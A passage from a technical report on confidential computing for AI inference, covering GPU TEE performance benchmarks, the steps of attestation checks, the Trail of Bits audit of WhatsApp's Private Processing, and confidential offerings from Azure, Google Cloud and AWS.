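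The other way is to attach an accelerator without such features to an enclave on the processor. Hardware rules can ensure that only the enclave's processor cores can use the accelerator, or the designer can treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as one TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach does not fully protect the data. Data crosses the link to the accelerator unencrypted, so anyone who can tap the link can read it. The designer also has to find other ways to isolate the accelerator's memory and disable its debugging and monitoring features.

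Pattern Labs and Anthropic give only one example of native support, NVIDIA's H100. Gu and colleagues mention research on other accelerators, including chips from the British company Graphcore. Neither paper documents a confidential mode for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's accelerators. Gu and colleagues also describe AMD's SEV-TIO, which lets a confidential VM on an AMD processor admit a verified device, but this does not establish that AMD's own accelerators can serve as that device. A customer offered confidential inference on any of these chips should ask which of the two designs the service uses and whether it encrypts the link to the processor.

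### Why a fast chip can still serve slowly

Yin and Wang found that a B300 chip in confidential mode multiplied large matrices, the main operation in a language model, at 0.998 of its normal speed. But when the chip served language models to many users at once, its throughput was typically 13% to 28% lower than with the mode off.

The difference comes from the transfer path. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and at each step the processor sends the GPU a few small lists of numbers and reads back the chosen tokens. Serving software normally hides this delay by preparing the next step while earlier transfers finish, but confidential mode largely prevents the overlap. All of a program's transfers share a small number of secure channels, so starting more at once does not help. Sixteen parallel streams of tiny copies took 39 microseconds per copy, against 40 for a single stream.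 The processor also has to wait for copies that the program has marked to run in the background. Each transfer to the GPU also needs a fixed set-up time, which Yin and Wang put at roughly 330 microseconds. For large transfers, confidential mode cut the speed from 55 to 11 GB/s.

When the serving program vLLM ran Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests, the protection cut throughput by 26%, from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second. Profiling showed that one type of small copy accounted for almost all of the delay. Each of the 1,138 copies took about 1.36 milliseconds longer, for a total of 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. But rewriting the copies barely helped, which suggests that the program was mostly waiting for other transfers to clear the channel.

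Switching off vLLM's overlapping scheduler helped much more. In a separate comparison, also with 128 requests, it raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Throughput with the same setting and confidential mode off was 4,153, so the protection itself reduced it by about 1%. But an unprotected GPU reaches 4,522 with the overlapping scheduler on, so a customer who moves from that set-up to the best confidential setting still loses about 9%. Yin and Wang also moved the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 requests, this reached 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 with confidential mode off. That is 92% of normal throughput and closes about half of the gap, although Yin and Wang describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap.

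The loss of speed depends heavily on how often a workload uses the link. GPT-OSS-120B lost 1% when it received 1.19 requests per second, because the link was idle most of the time. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, lost about a quarter. In a test that repeatedly moved saved KV caches back onto the GPU, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The relative loss also grows as chips get faster, because calculations take less time but transfers do not. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300.

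Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells confidential computing services, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown can be fixed. Their paper does openly report large losses in speed.

### How the other benchmarks compare

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found an even wider range of slowdowns on the B200. The serving program SGLang, as shipped, lost 34% to 39% of its speed with Qwen3-8B because confidential mode stopped it from transferring data while it calculated. After they patched SGLang to wait for transfers on a separate thread, a larger model on one GPU lost less than 1% in most tests.

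They found a second source of delay in the commands that start each calculation, which take about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Their run of Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM issued about 185 of these commands per step, enough to account for almost all of the 2.28 milliseconds added to each step. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of commands and submitting it as one unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown more to copies and scheduling than to commands, but both studies trace the single-GPU slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU.

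With several GPUs, NVLink encryption causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. On four B200s, it reduced the speed of common data exchanges among the GPUs by about 10%. A well-configured service using eight B200s lost about 3% of its speed when answers were 2,048 tokens long, but 14% when they were only 256 tokens long. The loss is smaller for long answers because processing the prompt requires the heaviest traffic between GPUs, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

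The Hopper benchmarks used software without these patches. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a machine rented from Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% for the two models they tested. They report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential speed instead of the normal speed. The wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%. With protection on, the larger model reached its limit at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while the unprotected machine rose to 1.01 with 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. They work at Anonym, which Mozilla owns, and ran their tests with Secure Boot switched off, so the results describe speed on a machine that was not fully secured.

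Schambach and colleagues measured the largest losses on Hopper, using an H200 and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. They report a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%, which fell as the server processed more requests at once. Their latency figures suggest that they, too, divided the slowdown by the confidential speed, in which case throughput was about 26% to 39% below normal. Some of them work at Scontain, whose software the paper evaluates, and at the cloud company STACKIT.

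The table compares the results with the same type of hardware running with confidential mode off.

| Study | Chips | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Gemma-4-31B, 128 simultaneous requests | 14% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Gemma-4-26B, mixture of experts | 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
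| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, patched SGLang | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 simultaneous requests, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64, 128-token answers | Probably 26% to 39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
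| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the chips, because the models, loads and software differ too much. NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance in its July 2026 post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, and "up to 98%" on its product page. The patched B200 results show that this is achievable. A customer who switches on confidential mode without changing the serving software should expect to lose considerably more than 2%, unless the service is lightly used.

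## How can a user check what is running before sending a prompt?

Before sending the prompt, the doctor's device has to compare several parts of the server's attestation report with the values it expects. Each comparison blocks a different attack, so skipping one can make the others useless.

### One complete check

Suppose the service runs in a confidential VM on an AMD processor. In the procedure that AMD describes, the Secure Processor computes the measurement while the VM is loading, one memory page at a time:

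Dₙ = SHA-384(Dₙ₋₁, SHA-384(page n), address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output, and Dₙ is the measurement after n pages. Each value depends on the one before, so changing a single byte or loading two pages in a different order changes the final result. In a typical set-up, the measurement covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up settings, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. It does not cover files the VM later reads from disk or programs it downloads.

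When the doctor's device connects, the check proceeds as follows:

1. The device sends a nonce, a random value that it has never used before.
2. The VM creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and gives the result to the Secure Processor, which puts it in a 64-byte field that the report reserves for the VM's own data.
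3. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, the VM's security settings and the firmware versions. It signs the report with a key specific to that chip and its firmware.
4. The device receives the report and the public key, and verifies a chain of certificates. AMD's root key vouches for a key for the processor family, which vouches for the chip's key. The device needs its own stored copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. It also checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
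5. The device reads the firmware's patch level from the chip's certificate and rejects versions with known flaws.
6. The device verifies the report's signature, compares the measurement with the expected hash and confirms that debugging is off.
7. The device hashes the public key and the nonce itself. If the result matches the field in the report, the private key belongs to the VM that the report describes.
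8. The device encrypts the prompt so that only that VM can read it. In practice, the key usually authenticates a TLS connection that ends inside the VM.

### What an attacker gains from a missing step

| Missing check | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Steal a VM's private key once, then keep presenting the old report that goes with it |
| Public key in the report | Show the device a genuine report from a real TEE while receiving the prompt under another key |
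| Certificate chain | Invent a report and sign it with a key of their own |
| Patch level | Exploit a known flaw in old firmware to forge reports |
| Measurement | Run a program that records prompts on a genuine, up-to-date chip |
| Debug setting | Start the expected software in a mode that lets the host read its memory |
| GPU report | Connect a device that poses as a protected GPU and copies the data |

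The link between the report and the connection is easy to get wrong. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a relay attack that can exploit such a mismatch. The attacker opens a connection to the real TEE, obtains a report and presents it to the user over a second connection. The attacker can then read the traffic on both connections unnoticed.

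A nonce alone does not stop this relay attack, because the attacker can pass the user's nonce on to the real TEE. Including the server's public key or certificate in the report stops it, unless the attacker has stolen the private key. A sound check still needs the nonce as well, to guard against old reports.

### Tying the processor and the GPU to the same machine

The processor's report does not cover the GPU, which has its own certificate and signing key. According to Gu and colleagues, an NVIDIA GPU derives this key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks the GPU's certificate, requests a signed report and compares each measurement with a list of allowed values. The GPU's report also includes a nonce, as Schambach and colleagues note, so an operator cannot reuse an old report.

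A valid processor report and a valid GPU report do not prove that the two chips work together. An operator could combine reports from two different servers and send the prompt to another, unprotected GPU. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest properties of large models, therefore treats the connection between the VM and the GPU as untrusted by default, and the VM itself must obtain the attestation of its assigned GPU.

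If the code that makes this check is part of the VM's measurement, the doctor's device can rely on the processor's report alone, because the expected measurement implies that the VM will reject a GPU that fails the check. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) instead describes a system that puts the GPU's report in the user-data field of the processor's report, so that one signature covers both. But the VM's software fills in that field, so the device still has to verify from the measurement that this software gets the GPU report from the GPU it actually uses.

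Neither arrangement shows where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that current attestations certify which code is running but not whether the hardware is in a trusted data centre, so a genuine chip in an attacker's workshop can produce an equally valid report. The paper proposes combining the VM's report with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component, to show that both come from the same chassis in a known data centre.

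### Releasing the weights

The owner of a secret model can use attestation to decide whether to release the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the procedure. The VM starts with an encrypted model and no key. A program inside the VM collects the hardware reports and sends them to a key broker, which controls access to the key. The broker passes the reports to a verification service, which compares them with reference values and can delegate part of the work to NVIDIA or Intel. If the reports pass, the broker issues a token that the VM exchanges for the key. The VM then decrypts the model in protected memory.

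Without this check, the host could start an altered copy of the VM, receive the key and save the weights. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* describes a system in which the server sends the key to the VM's encrypted disk in a form that only the requesting VM can decrypt. If attestation fails, the launch stops and the disk stays encrypted. The VM must also repeat the attestation about every 72 minutes from the same internet address, which makes it harder to run a copy of the disk on another machine.

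NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to individual requests. A start-up check is enough for a model owner who has a single key to release. A user who connects a week later still needs to know that the connection leads to the same VM, so the user's device has to make its own check.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) proposes a service in which one company supplies an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model, and a client supplies the prompt. Each party directly verifies the VM and its TLS key before releasing anything, so neither has to rely on the other's check or on a key broker run by a third party.

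### What a matching hash proves

A program has a valid hash whether it deletes prompts or forwards every one to its developer. So if a provider publishes the expected hash without the code, a match proves only that the server is running the program the provider chose. That still rules out tampering by the cloud company, but it doesn't protect the user from the provider.

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) explains how a reproducible build connects the hash to the program's behaviour. Attestation links the service to a particular compiled program, but a reviewer judges what that program does by reading its source code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical program and can compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. Few users have the skill or time for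 this, but experts can do it and publish the hashes they have verified.

Reproducible builds are rare. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 TEE applications from a list of open-source projects and from two cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, the source code was missing or there was no reference measurement or program to compare a rebuild with. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27. They succeeded with seven by following public instructions and with three more after help from the developers. The remaining 91% of the sample was not reproducible.

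Many of the obstacles to reproducing a build were mundane. One Microsoft framework produced a matching program only when the researchers used the same folder path as the original build. Two other products generated a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured code, so no two builds could match. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed said they did not prioritise or consider reproducibility.

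Most of the sample used Intel's older SGX, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to current AI services, which mostly use confidential VMs. For these newer systems, the researchers rebuilt all four AMD SEV-SNP projects that had published the necessary material, but none of the three Intel TDX projects in the sample was reproducible.

An alternative to a reproducible build is an attestable build, in which a TEE compiles the program and signs a report linking the source's hash to the result. According to *Kettle* (2026), the verifier then doesn't have to repeat the build but must trust the hardware that did it. The verifier also needs to know that the build environment is sound. In Kettle's design, the verifier rebuilds that environment from public source and confirms its measurement.

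*Attestable Audit* (2026) applies this idea to private code. The builder publishes a hash of the source, a hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program, but not the source or the program itself. A reviewer who has read the source under a confidentiality agreement could confirm that a service runs that version. Users would have to trust the reviewer's judgement, but this is better than trusting the provider alone.

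### What transparency logs add

A provider that publishes harmless code could still run a different version for one targeted user. A transparency log makes this harder to hide, because the user's device accepts a measurement only with proof that it appears in a public, append-only log. An attacker must therefore leave a record that outsiders can find to get the device to accept a malicious version.

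WhatsApp uses such a log, maintained by Cloudflare, for its AI features. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) lists TEE images and hashes of the model's instructions among the entries. The WhatsApp app connects to a TEE only with a proof signed by Cloudflare. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the security standard as "eventual transparency", meaning that malicious code may run for a while if somebody is likely to discover it eventually. The log therefore deters attackers, but it cannot protect the prompts that malicious code reads before anyone discovers it.

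Discovery also requires someone to obtain and understand the logged program. Meta planned to publish the VM images but show private material, such as model weights, only to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Hess and colleagues recommended a fixed limit on the delay between logging an image and releasing it.

The log can be a weak point. Cloudflare signed snapshots without linking each one to its predecessor. If it colluded with Meta, it could show one history to an early observer and another to a later one, and the two would have to compare every snapshot to notice. Hess and colleagues suggested including each snapshot's hash in the next one. Two observers whose latest hashes matched would then know that they had seen the same history.

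### Who makes the check

The doctor gets the strongest assurance when their own device checks the report. A gateway can carry the report and the encrypted prompt, but it cannot alter either unnoticed. The doctor still has to trust the app that checks the report. For example, Meta writes the WhatsApp app that verifies Meta's servers, and it builds AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key into the app. A malicious update could skip the check, so independent researchers need to inspect the app as well as the server.

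If a gateway makes the check for the doctor, the doctor has to trust it to check honestly and to send the prompt to the right key. If the provider checks only its own servers, it may detect tampering by a cloud company or an intruder, but the user gets no evidence of whether the provider itself has tampered with them. Outside services such as NVIDIA's can verify the evidence and return a signed result, which is convenient but adds another party to trust.

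A TEE can also make checks for the user. The WhatsApp app verifies one TEE, called the orchestrator, which verifies the others, including those that run the model. The phone never examines the model server's report, but this is safer than relying on an ordinary gateway because the phone has verified the measurement of the software that makes the later checks. The user still depends on that software being correct, and the version that Trail of Bits first reviewed never checked the GPUs' attestation.

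### What the audit of WhatsApp's system found

Meta built Private Processing to summarise users' messages without being able to read them. Six consultants from Trail of Bits examined it in February 2025, before its launch, with full access to the source code and the machines. Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could read user data during processing or kept it afterwards, but they reported 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The eight high-severity findings all concerned attestation, inputs that it failed to cover, or the log and builds needed to interpret a measurement, rather than flaws in the memory encryption.

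The first of these involved environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The host supplied them on a disk image that the measurement did not cover. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have put malicious code on the same disk, disguised as a log proof, and used LD_PRELOAD to run it with full privileges. The attestation would have stayed valid while the code copied users' messages. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables and limits their values to 50 characters, with no slashes or other characters that could form a file path.

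ACPI tables created a similar gap because the hypervisor supplied them after the measurement. These tables describe the hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that run during start-up. The auditors wrote a table describing a fake device, which changed a chosen location in the VM's memory during start-up. Meta replaced the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, with one that checks the table against an expected hash. That hash is now part of the measurement.

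WhatsApp's app mistakenly relied on the firmware version number in the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify. An attacker with vulnerable old firmware could have claimed to run the latest release. AMD's certificate reliably shows which version a signing key belongs to, because AMD gives each version a different key and old firmware cannot derive the key for a newer version. The app now compares the report with the certificate and enforces a minimum version.

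The reports also lacked a nonce. They contained the TEE's public key, so an ordinary relay would have failed, but an attacker who broke into one VM and stole its private key could have kept using the old report on any computer. Meta's reports now include the random value that the app sends at the start of each TLS connection.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* recommends going further and using a value derived from the whole exchange that sets up the connection. An attacker who steals a key that the TEE is still using could copy the app's random value into a separate connection to the TEE and receive a fresh report. With the recommended value, the app would notice, because the full exchange would differ between the two connections.

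Meta fully fixed two other high-severity issues. In the first, the VM enabled confidential mode without verifying the GPU's report, so an insider could have inserted a device that imitated a GPU and logged the data. The VM now verifies the GPUs and the switches that connect them before starting the service. In the second, the app accepted proofs from any of Meta's logs at Cloudflare, including test logs that nobody monitored. It now accepts proofs only from a trusted set of logs.

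By the final report in August 2025, Meta had fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four, two of them high-severity. The app had accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip, even though keys stolen from some chips were already available online. Meta now publishes the certificates of its approved chips in a log, but outsiders cannot confirm from the log that those chips are sound. Meta considers this sufficient for now and plans to add a cryptographic check of the host.

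The other is that outsiders still cannot fully reproduce the VM images. Hess and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bootloader that compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. An engineer could slip this change into a routine update, have the new measurement logged, and then try variations of a malicious file until one matched those four bytes. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its controls on what goes into them, which makes such a change easier to catch internally. It says it is working towards reproducible builds.

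The remaining partly fixed problems are less serious. Meta enforces some of AMD's optional security settings but said that its current kernel did not support the rest. It also kept an outdated version of the encryption library OpenSSL because the newest version was much slower and the auditors had found no practical way to exploit the known flaws.

Meta left eight issues open, all of low or informational severity:

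| Open issue | Meta's reason |
|---|---|
| Insiders might target users by region | The attack becomes harder as usage grows; Meta plans to change how the app obtains access tokens |
| The app may write sensitive data to logs | Code review and collecting less data reduce the risk |
| Usage statistics might help insiders single out a user | Meta has seen no evidence that its logs allow this |
| A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic | An upgrade is under way, and users' anonymity makes the attack unlikely |
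| The size of an encrypted answer is visible | The attack is sophisticated and reveals little about unidentified users |
| Hashes of private files leave out the file names | The files cannot run code in the VM, and internal controls limit the attack |
| Splitting text into tokens may leak information through the processor's cache | Meta will follow the research and keep strengthening its defences |
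| The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty | An attack would require two companies to collude; a later design will remove the dependence |

The audit lists the file-name issue as resolved in its opening summary but as open in its detailed review. Because the logged hash doesn't cover file names, an engineer could rename approved files so that the system uses one in place of another, without changing the hash. Meta's answer is partly convincing because the company has replaced the software that could execute code hidden in model files. Its appeal to internal controls is weaker because Meta designed the system to protect against its own engineers.

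## What do cloud companies offer customers who run their own models?

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out confidential VMs with a protected GPU, in which chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA enforce the isolation. AWS also rents out GPU machines, but relies mainly on its own hardware and hypervisor to isolate customers' data and produce the attestation evidence. The generally available confidential GPU VMs that Microsoft and Google list have only one GPU each, which is too few for the largest models. In all three clouds, the customer installs the model and has to secure the software around it.

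### Confidential VMs with one GPU

Azure's NCCads H100 v5 machine combines AMD SEV-SNP with one NVIDIA H100. Microsoft opened it to testers in November 2023 (*Preview*, 2023), and *Now in General Availability* (Su) later announced its full release on NVIDIA's blog. In March 2026 it was still the only confidential GPU family Microsoft listed. It has 40 processor cores, 320 GiB of main memory and 94 GB of GPU memory, and the TEE covers both the VM and the GPU. Microsoft designed it to keep out the hypervisor and the host's management software, and therefore Microsoft's own operators. The customer can request attestation.

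Google has two such machines. The A3 combines Intel TDX with one H100 and has been generally available since 31 July 2025, but it is hard to use for a permanent service. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists it in only three zones (separate locations within Google's regions) as of September 2026. Customers can't reserve one in advance. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, Google offers it either as spot capacity, which it can take back, or under a scheme that limits each run to seven days.

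The G4, which has one RTX Pro 6000, is much easier to get than the A3. Google Cloud made it generally available on 7 August 2026, in 36 zones, and customers can rent it on demand or reserve it. However, its processor protection is weaker. Google lists it with the original AMD SEV, which lacks SEV-SNP's integrity protection, and offers SEV-SNP only on a machine type without GPUs. The RTX Pro 6000's memory chips are also easier to reach physically than an H100's. The A3 is therefore the better choice for a customer who wants protection from Google itself, though it is less convenient.

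Attestation on the G4 is also unclear. Google's labels for operating-system images mention attestation for SEV-SNP and TDX, but not for SEV. Yet *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a customer who chose the G4 to get hardware-signed attestation of both the processor and the GPU. A prospective customer should ask Google which key signs the processor's part of the evidence.

A virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a software version of the security component that records what a machine loads at start-up. If the cloud company's host software runs the virtual TPM, the company could falsify its records, so the TPM belongs in the TCB. If the virtual TPM runs inside the TEE and the chip's own report covers it, the host can't alter it unnoticed. It is unclear which arrangement Azure's and Google's GPU machines use.

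### Larger systems in preview

Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes a technology preview of a larger confidential system, built on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. The full rack has 72 GPUs, but the demonstration for Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026 uses one server with four. Microsoft chose a model with 397 billion parameters for the demonstration. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size need about 199 GB, more than twice the memory of Azure's H100.

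In this preview, the customer controls the whole server, including the host operating system, instead of a VM on Microsoft's host. Microsoft calls this a confidential bare metal instance. The TCB therefore includes the customer's host system but excludes Microsoft's operators. It also excludes the server's boot firmware and remote-management controller, because the chip starts a new chain of measurements for the customer's system instead of trusting the boot firmware.

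Before the model loads, a small verifier on the server checks a signed token for the platform's firmware, another for the customer's kernel, and a report from each GPU. It confirms that the two tokens belong together and compares the GPU measurements with NVIDIA's known-good values. The signatures lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate. This design removes Microsoft's hypervisor, but a flaw in the customer's host kernel could expose everything on the server. Microsoft presents the preview as a step towards future products.

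Google announced the TPU 8tx, a confidential system for its own AI chips, on 9 November 2026. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presents it as one of two additions to the company's eighth generation of TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the hosts are AMD processors with SEV, which check each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says prompts and weights are encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, while hardware isolation protects them during processing on the TPU. Google has not published key security details, and its documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential VMs when TechRadar wrote in mid-November.

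### Kubernetes nodes and ready-made parts

Many companies run their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Kubernetes distributes containers across a group of machines called nodes. A confidential node is itself a confidential VM, so customers can keep their existing containers.

In November 2026, Microsoft made confidential nodes with Intel TDX generally available for Azure Container Linux and available in preview for Ubuntu 26.04. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) mentions no GPUs for these nodes, and the demonstration it describes of TDISP, the standard that removes the bounce buffer, uses a network card. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists confidential nodes with H100s as generally available, and Google added G4 nodes in preview in June 2026. Google's confidential GPU machines cannot form clusters for workloads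 that span several machines, so Kubernetes can run many copies of a small model on them but cannot spread one large model across them.

In a managed Kubernetes service, the cloud company normally runs the control software that assigns containers to each node. Encrypting a node's memory does not stop that software from sending the node a malicious container. The customer needs a rule inside the node that accepts only approved containers, and the measurement has to cover that rule.

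Google also provides parts for building a private service. Confidential Space lets several organisations combine data without showing it to one another or to Google. Whoever operates the program can't see the data either, so an administrator at one hospital could not read another hospital's records. In June 2026, Google made Confidential Space generally available with H100s and made Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, generally available as an outside verifier for it. An organisation can therefore wait for Intel to check the evidence before releasing its keys.

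Google's open-source Prompt Encryption SDKs connect the user's application to the inference server inside the TEE. They have a part in each, and together the two parts check attestation and encrypt prompts and answers. With these tools, the customer still has to choose and operate the model. It is unclear whether any of the three companies currently sells a managed confidential inference service, in which the company would do that work.

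### How AWS's design differs

AWS bases its offering on the Nitro System, which underlies all its modern virtual machines, or instances, and consists of the AWS hypervisor, separate cards for storage and networking, and a security chip that guards the firmware. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president, lists no remote login, command line or debugging interface that an employee could use. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS system or person has a mechanism to read an instance's memory. AWS makes the same claim about data that customers send to a GPU, and its service terms include restrictions on operator access.

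AWS customers can get evidence of what software is running in two ways. Nitro Enclaves, launched in 2020, can attest to their code, but they have no GPU, so they suit key handling or small models. EC2 instance attestation covers whole instances, including those with GPUs and AI chips, and became generally available on 23 September 2025 (AWS, 2025). The customer builds a machine image, which can exclude all logins, even by the customer's own administrators. A virtual TPM called NitroTPM then measures the boot software and signs the results. According to AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances*, customers can tie a key to those measurements so that a changed system cannot use it. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can also check the evidence before releasing a key, according to a transcript of an AWS talk on DEV Community.

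| Offering and status | Processor TEE | Accelerator | Several GPUs | Who verifies attestation | Who holds keys | Provider's firmware or virtual TPM in the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5, generally available | AMD SEV-SNP | H100 | No | Customer requests it; verifier unclear | Chips hold memory keys; customer should control disk and model keys | Unclear |
| Azure bare metal, technology preview | NVIDIA Vera | Rubin | Four in the demonstration | Local program in the demonstration | Same division | Boot firmware and management controller outside; other platform firmware measured |
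| Google A3, generally available | Intel TDX | H100 | No | Customer; Intel or Google in Confidential Space | Same division | Unclear |
| Google G4, generally available | AMD SEV, without SNP | RTX Pro 6000 | No | Unclear | Same division | Unclear |
| Google TPU 8tx, announced | AMD SEV | TPU | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AWS instance attestation, generally available | None required; AWS hypervisor isolates | GPUs and AI chips | Yes | Customer, a third party or AWS KMS | Customer or AWS KMS | Both inside |
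| AWS Nitro Enclaves, generally available | None required; AWS hypervisor isolates | None | No | Customer or AWS KMS | Customer or AWS KMS | Firmware and hypervisor inside |

The difference would matter if someone installed a malicious hypervisor. On Azure's H100 machine, AMD's processor would still block the hypervisor from reading the VM's data, and the hypervisor could not forge the chip's signed report. On an ordinary AWS instance, the hypervisor enforces the isolation, so a malicious one could read the memory. AWS also supplies the TPM that signs the evidence. Its statement about operator access therefore describes what AWS has built and promised. With a memory-encrypting TEE, a second company's hardware restricts the cloud company's access.

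AWS sells instances with AMD SEV-SNP, which encrypts each instance's memory with a separate key. It is unclear whether customers can combine this with NVIDIA's confidential mode. When AWS launched instances with NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs on 1 December 2026, its chief executive credited Nitro with the added security. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), an account of the speech, does not mention NVIDIA's confidential mode.

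AWS has a reasonable case for its design. It distinguishes between protecting data from the cloud company and protecting it from the customer's own staff, and argues that Nitro provides the first to every customer, so no special type of machine is needed. The security company NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and, by Wilson's account, affirmed all of AWS's security claims. In 2026 AWS added the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines (VMs). AWS supports it with 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof, covering memory errors, mistakes in the isolation logic and unauthorised flows of information between VMs.

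Chip makers' TEEs have flaws as well. Google's release notes list a vulnerability in TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting SEV-SNP in April. A small, formally verified hypervisor may well contain fewer mistakes than a commercial processor's complicated firmware. AWS's approach also doesn't depend on the encrypted transfers that slow down GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

The main objection is that the customer depends on AWS for both the isolation and the evidence of it. A proof shows that a particular program is correct, but the customer must rely on AWS's claim that the server is running that program. NCC Group's review can't confirm this either, and it took place three years before AWS launched the Isolation Engine. If AWS secretly deployed a different hypervisor, AWS's attestation might not reveal the change.

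AWS's design suits a customer mainly worried about intruders or its own administrators, particularly if its model needs several GPUs. A customer that wants technical evidence that it is protected from the cloud company itself is better served by a machine whose isolation and attestation come from a chip maker. That customer still depends on the cloud company to guard the building, install firmware updates and keep the service running.

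### What the customer still has to secure

Microsoft warns that confidential hardware alone does not keep out a customer's own administrators or the applications they authorise. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* similarly describes its tools as building blocks that the customer must configure. The customer must secure five main areas.

Google's customers have to install the NVIDIA driver themselves, configure its encryption and restart the VM before using confidential mode. Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up, is off unless they select it. Google's instructions have them do the setup through a remote login. Anyone who keeps that login can later read prompts from inside the VM, so a production system should remove it or restrict it tightly.

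The customer must keep the inference server up to date and make sure the user's encrypted connection ends inside the VM, not at the cloud's load balancer.

Error messages and debugging tools can copy prompts out of the TEE. Google's SEV-SNP and TDX machines do not support kdump, which saves memory after a crash, and Google directs customers to the console logs instead. Console output leaves the protected memory, so the program should never print prompts to the console.

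**Storage.** The cloud company may be able to decrypt disks that use its standard encryption, so the customer needs to encrypt disks and backups inside the VM with keys that the host can't read.

**Key-release rules.** A key service should release keys only to a VM that passes the full attestation check. The customer also has to limit who can change the release rules, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could otherwise approve a malicious VM.

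Maintaining the rules takes continual work. Google changed the format of its SEV-SNP reports in October 2025 and warned that customers' checking software might fail. A few months earlier, attestation had stopped working on two operating-system versions. An administrator under pressure to restore service might turn off the check, so the customer needs a tested way to update it. Google's GPU machines stop during maintenance and restart afterwards, so the key service must be able to approve a VM at any hour.

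Microsoft is previewing local sealing, a feature for outages that lets a confidential VM restore its encrypted state without contacting the attestation and key services. This could keep a hospital's system running, but the customer should first find out whether it would also let a VM with a newly discovered flaw restart without a fresh check.

### A hospital rents a GPU

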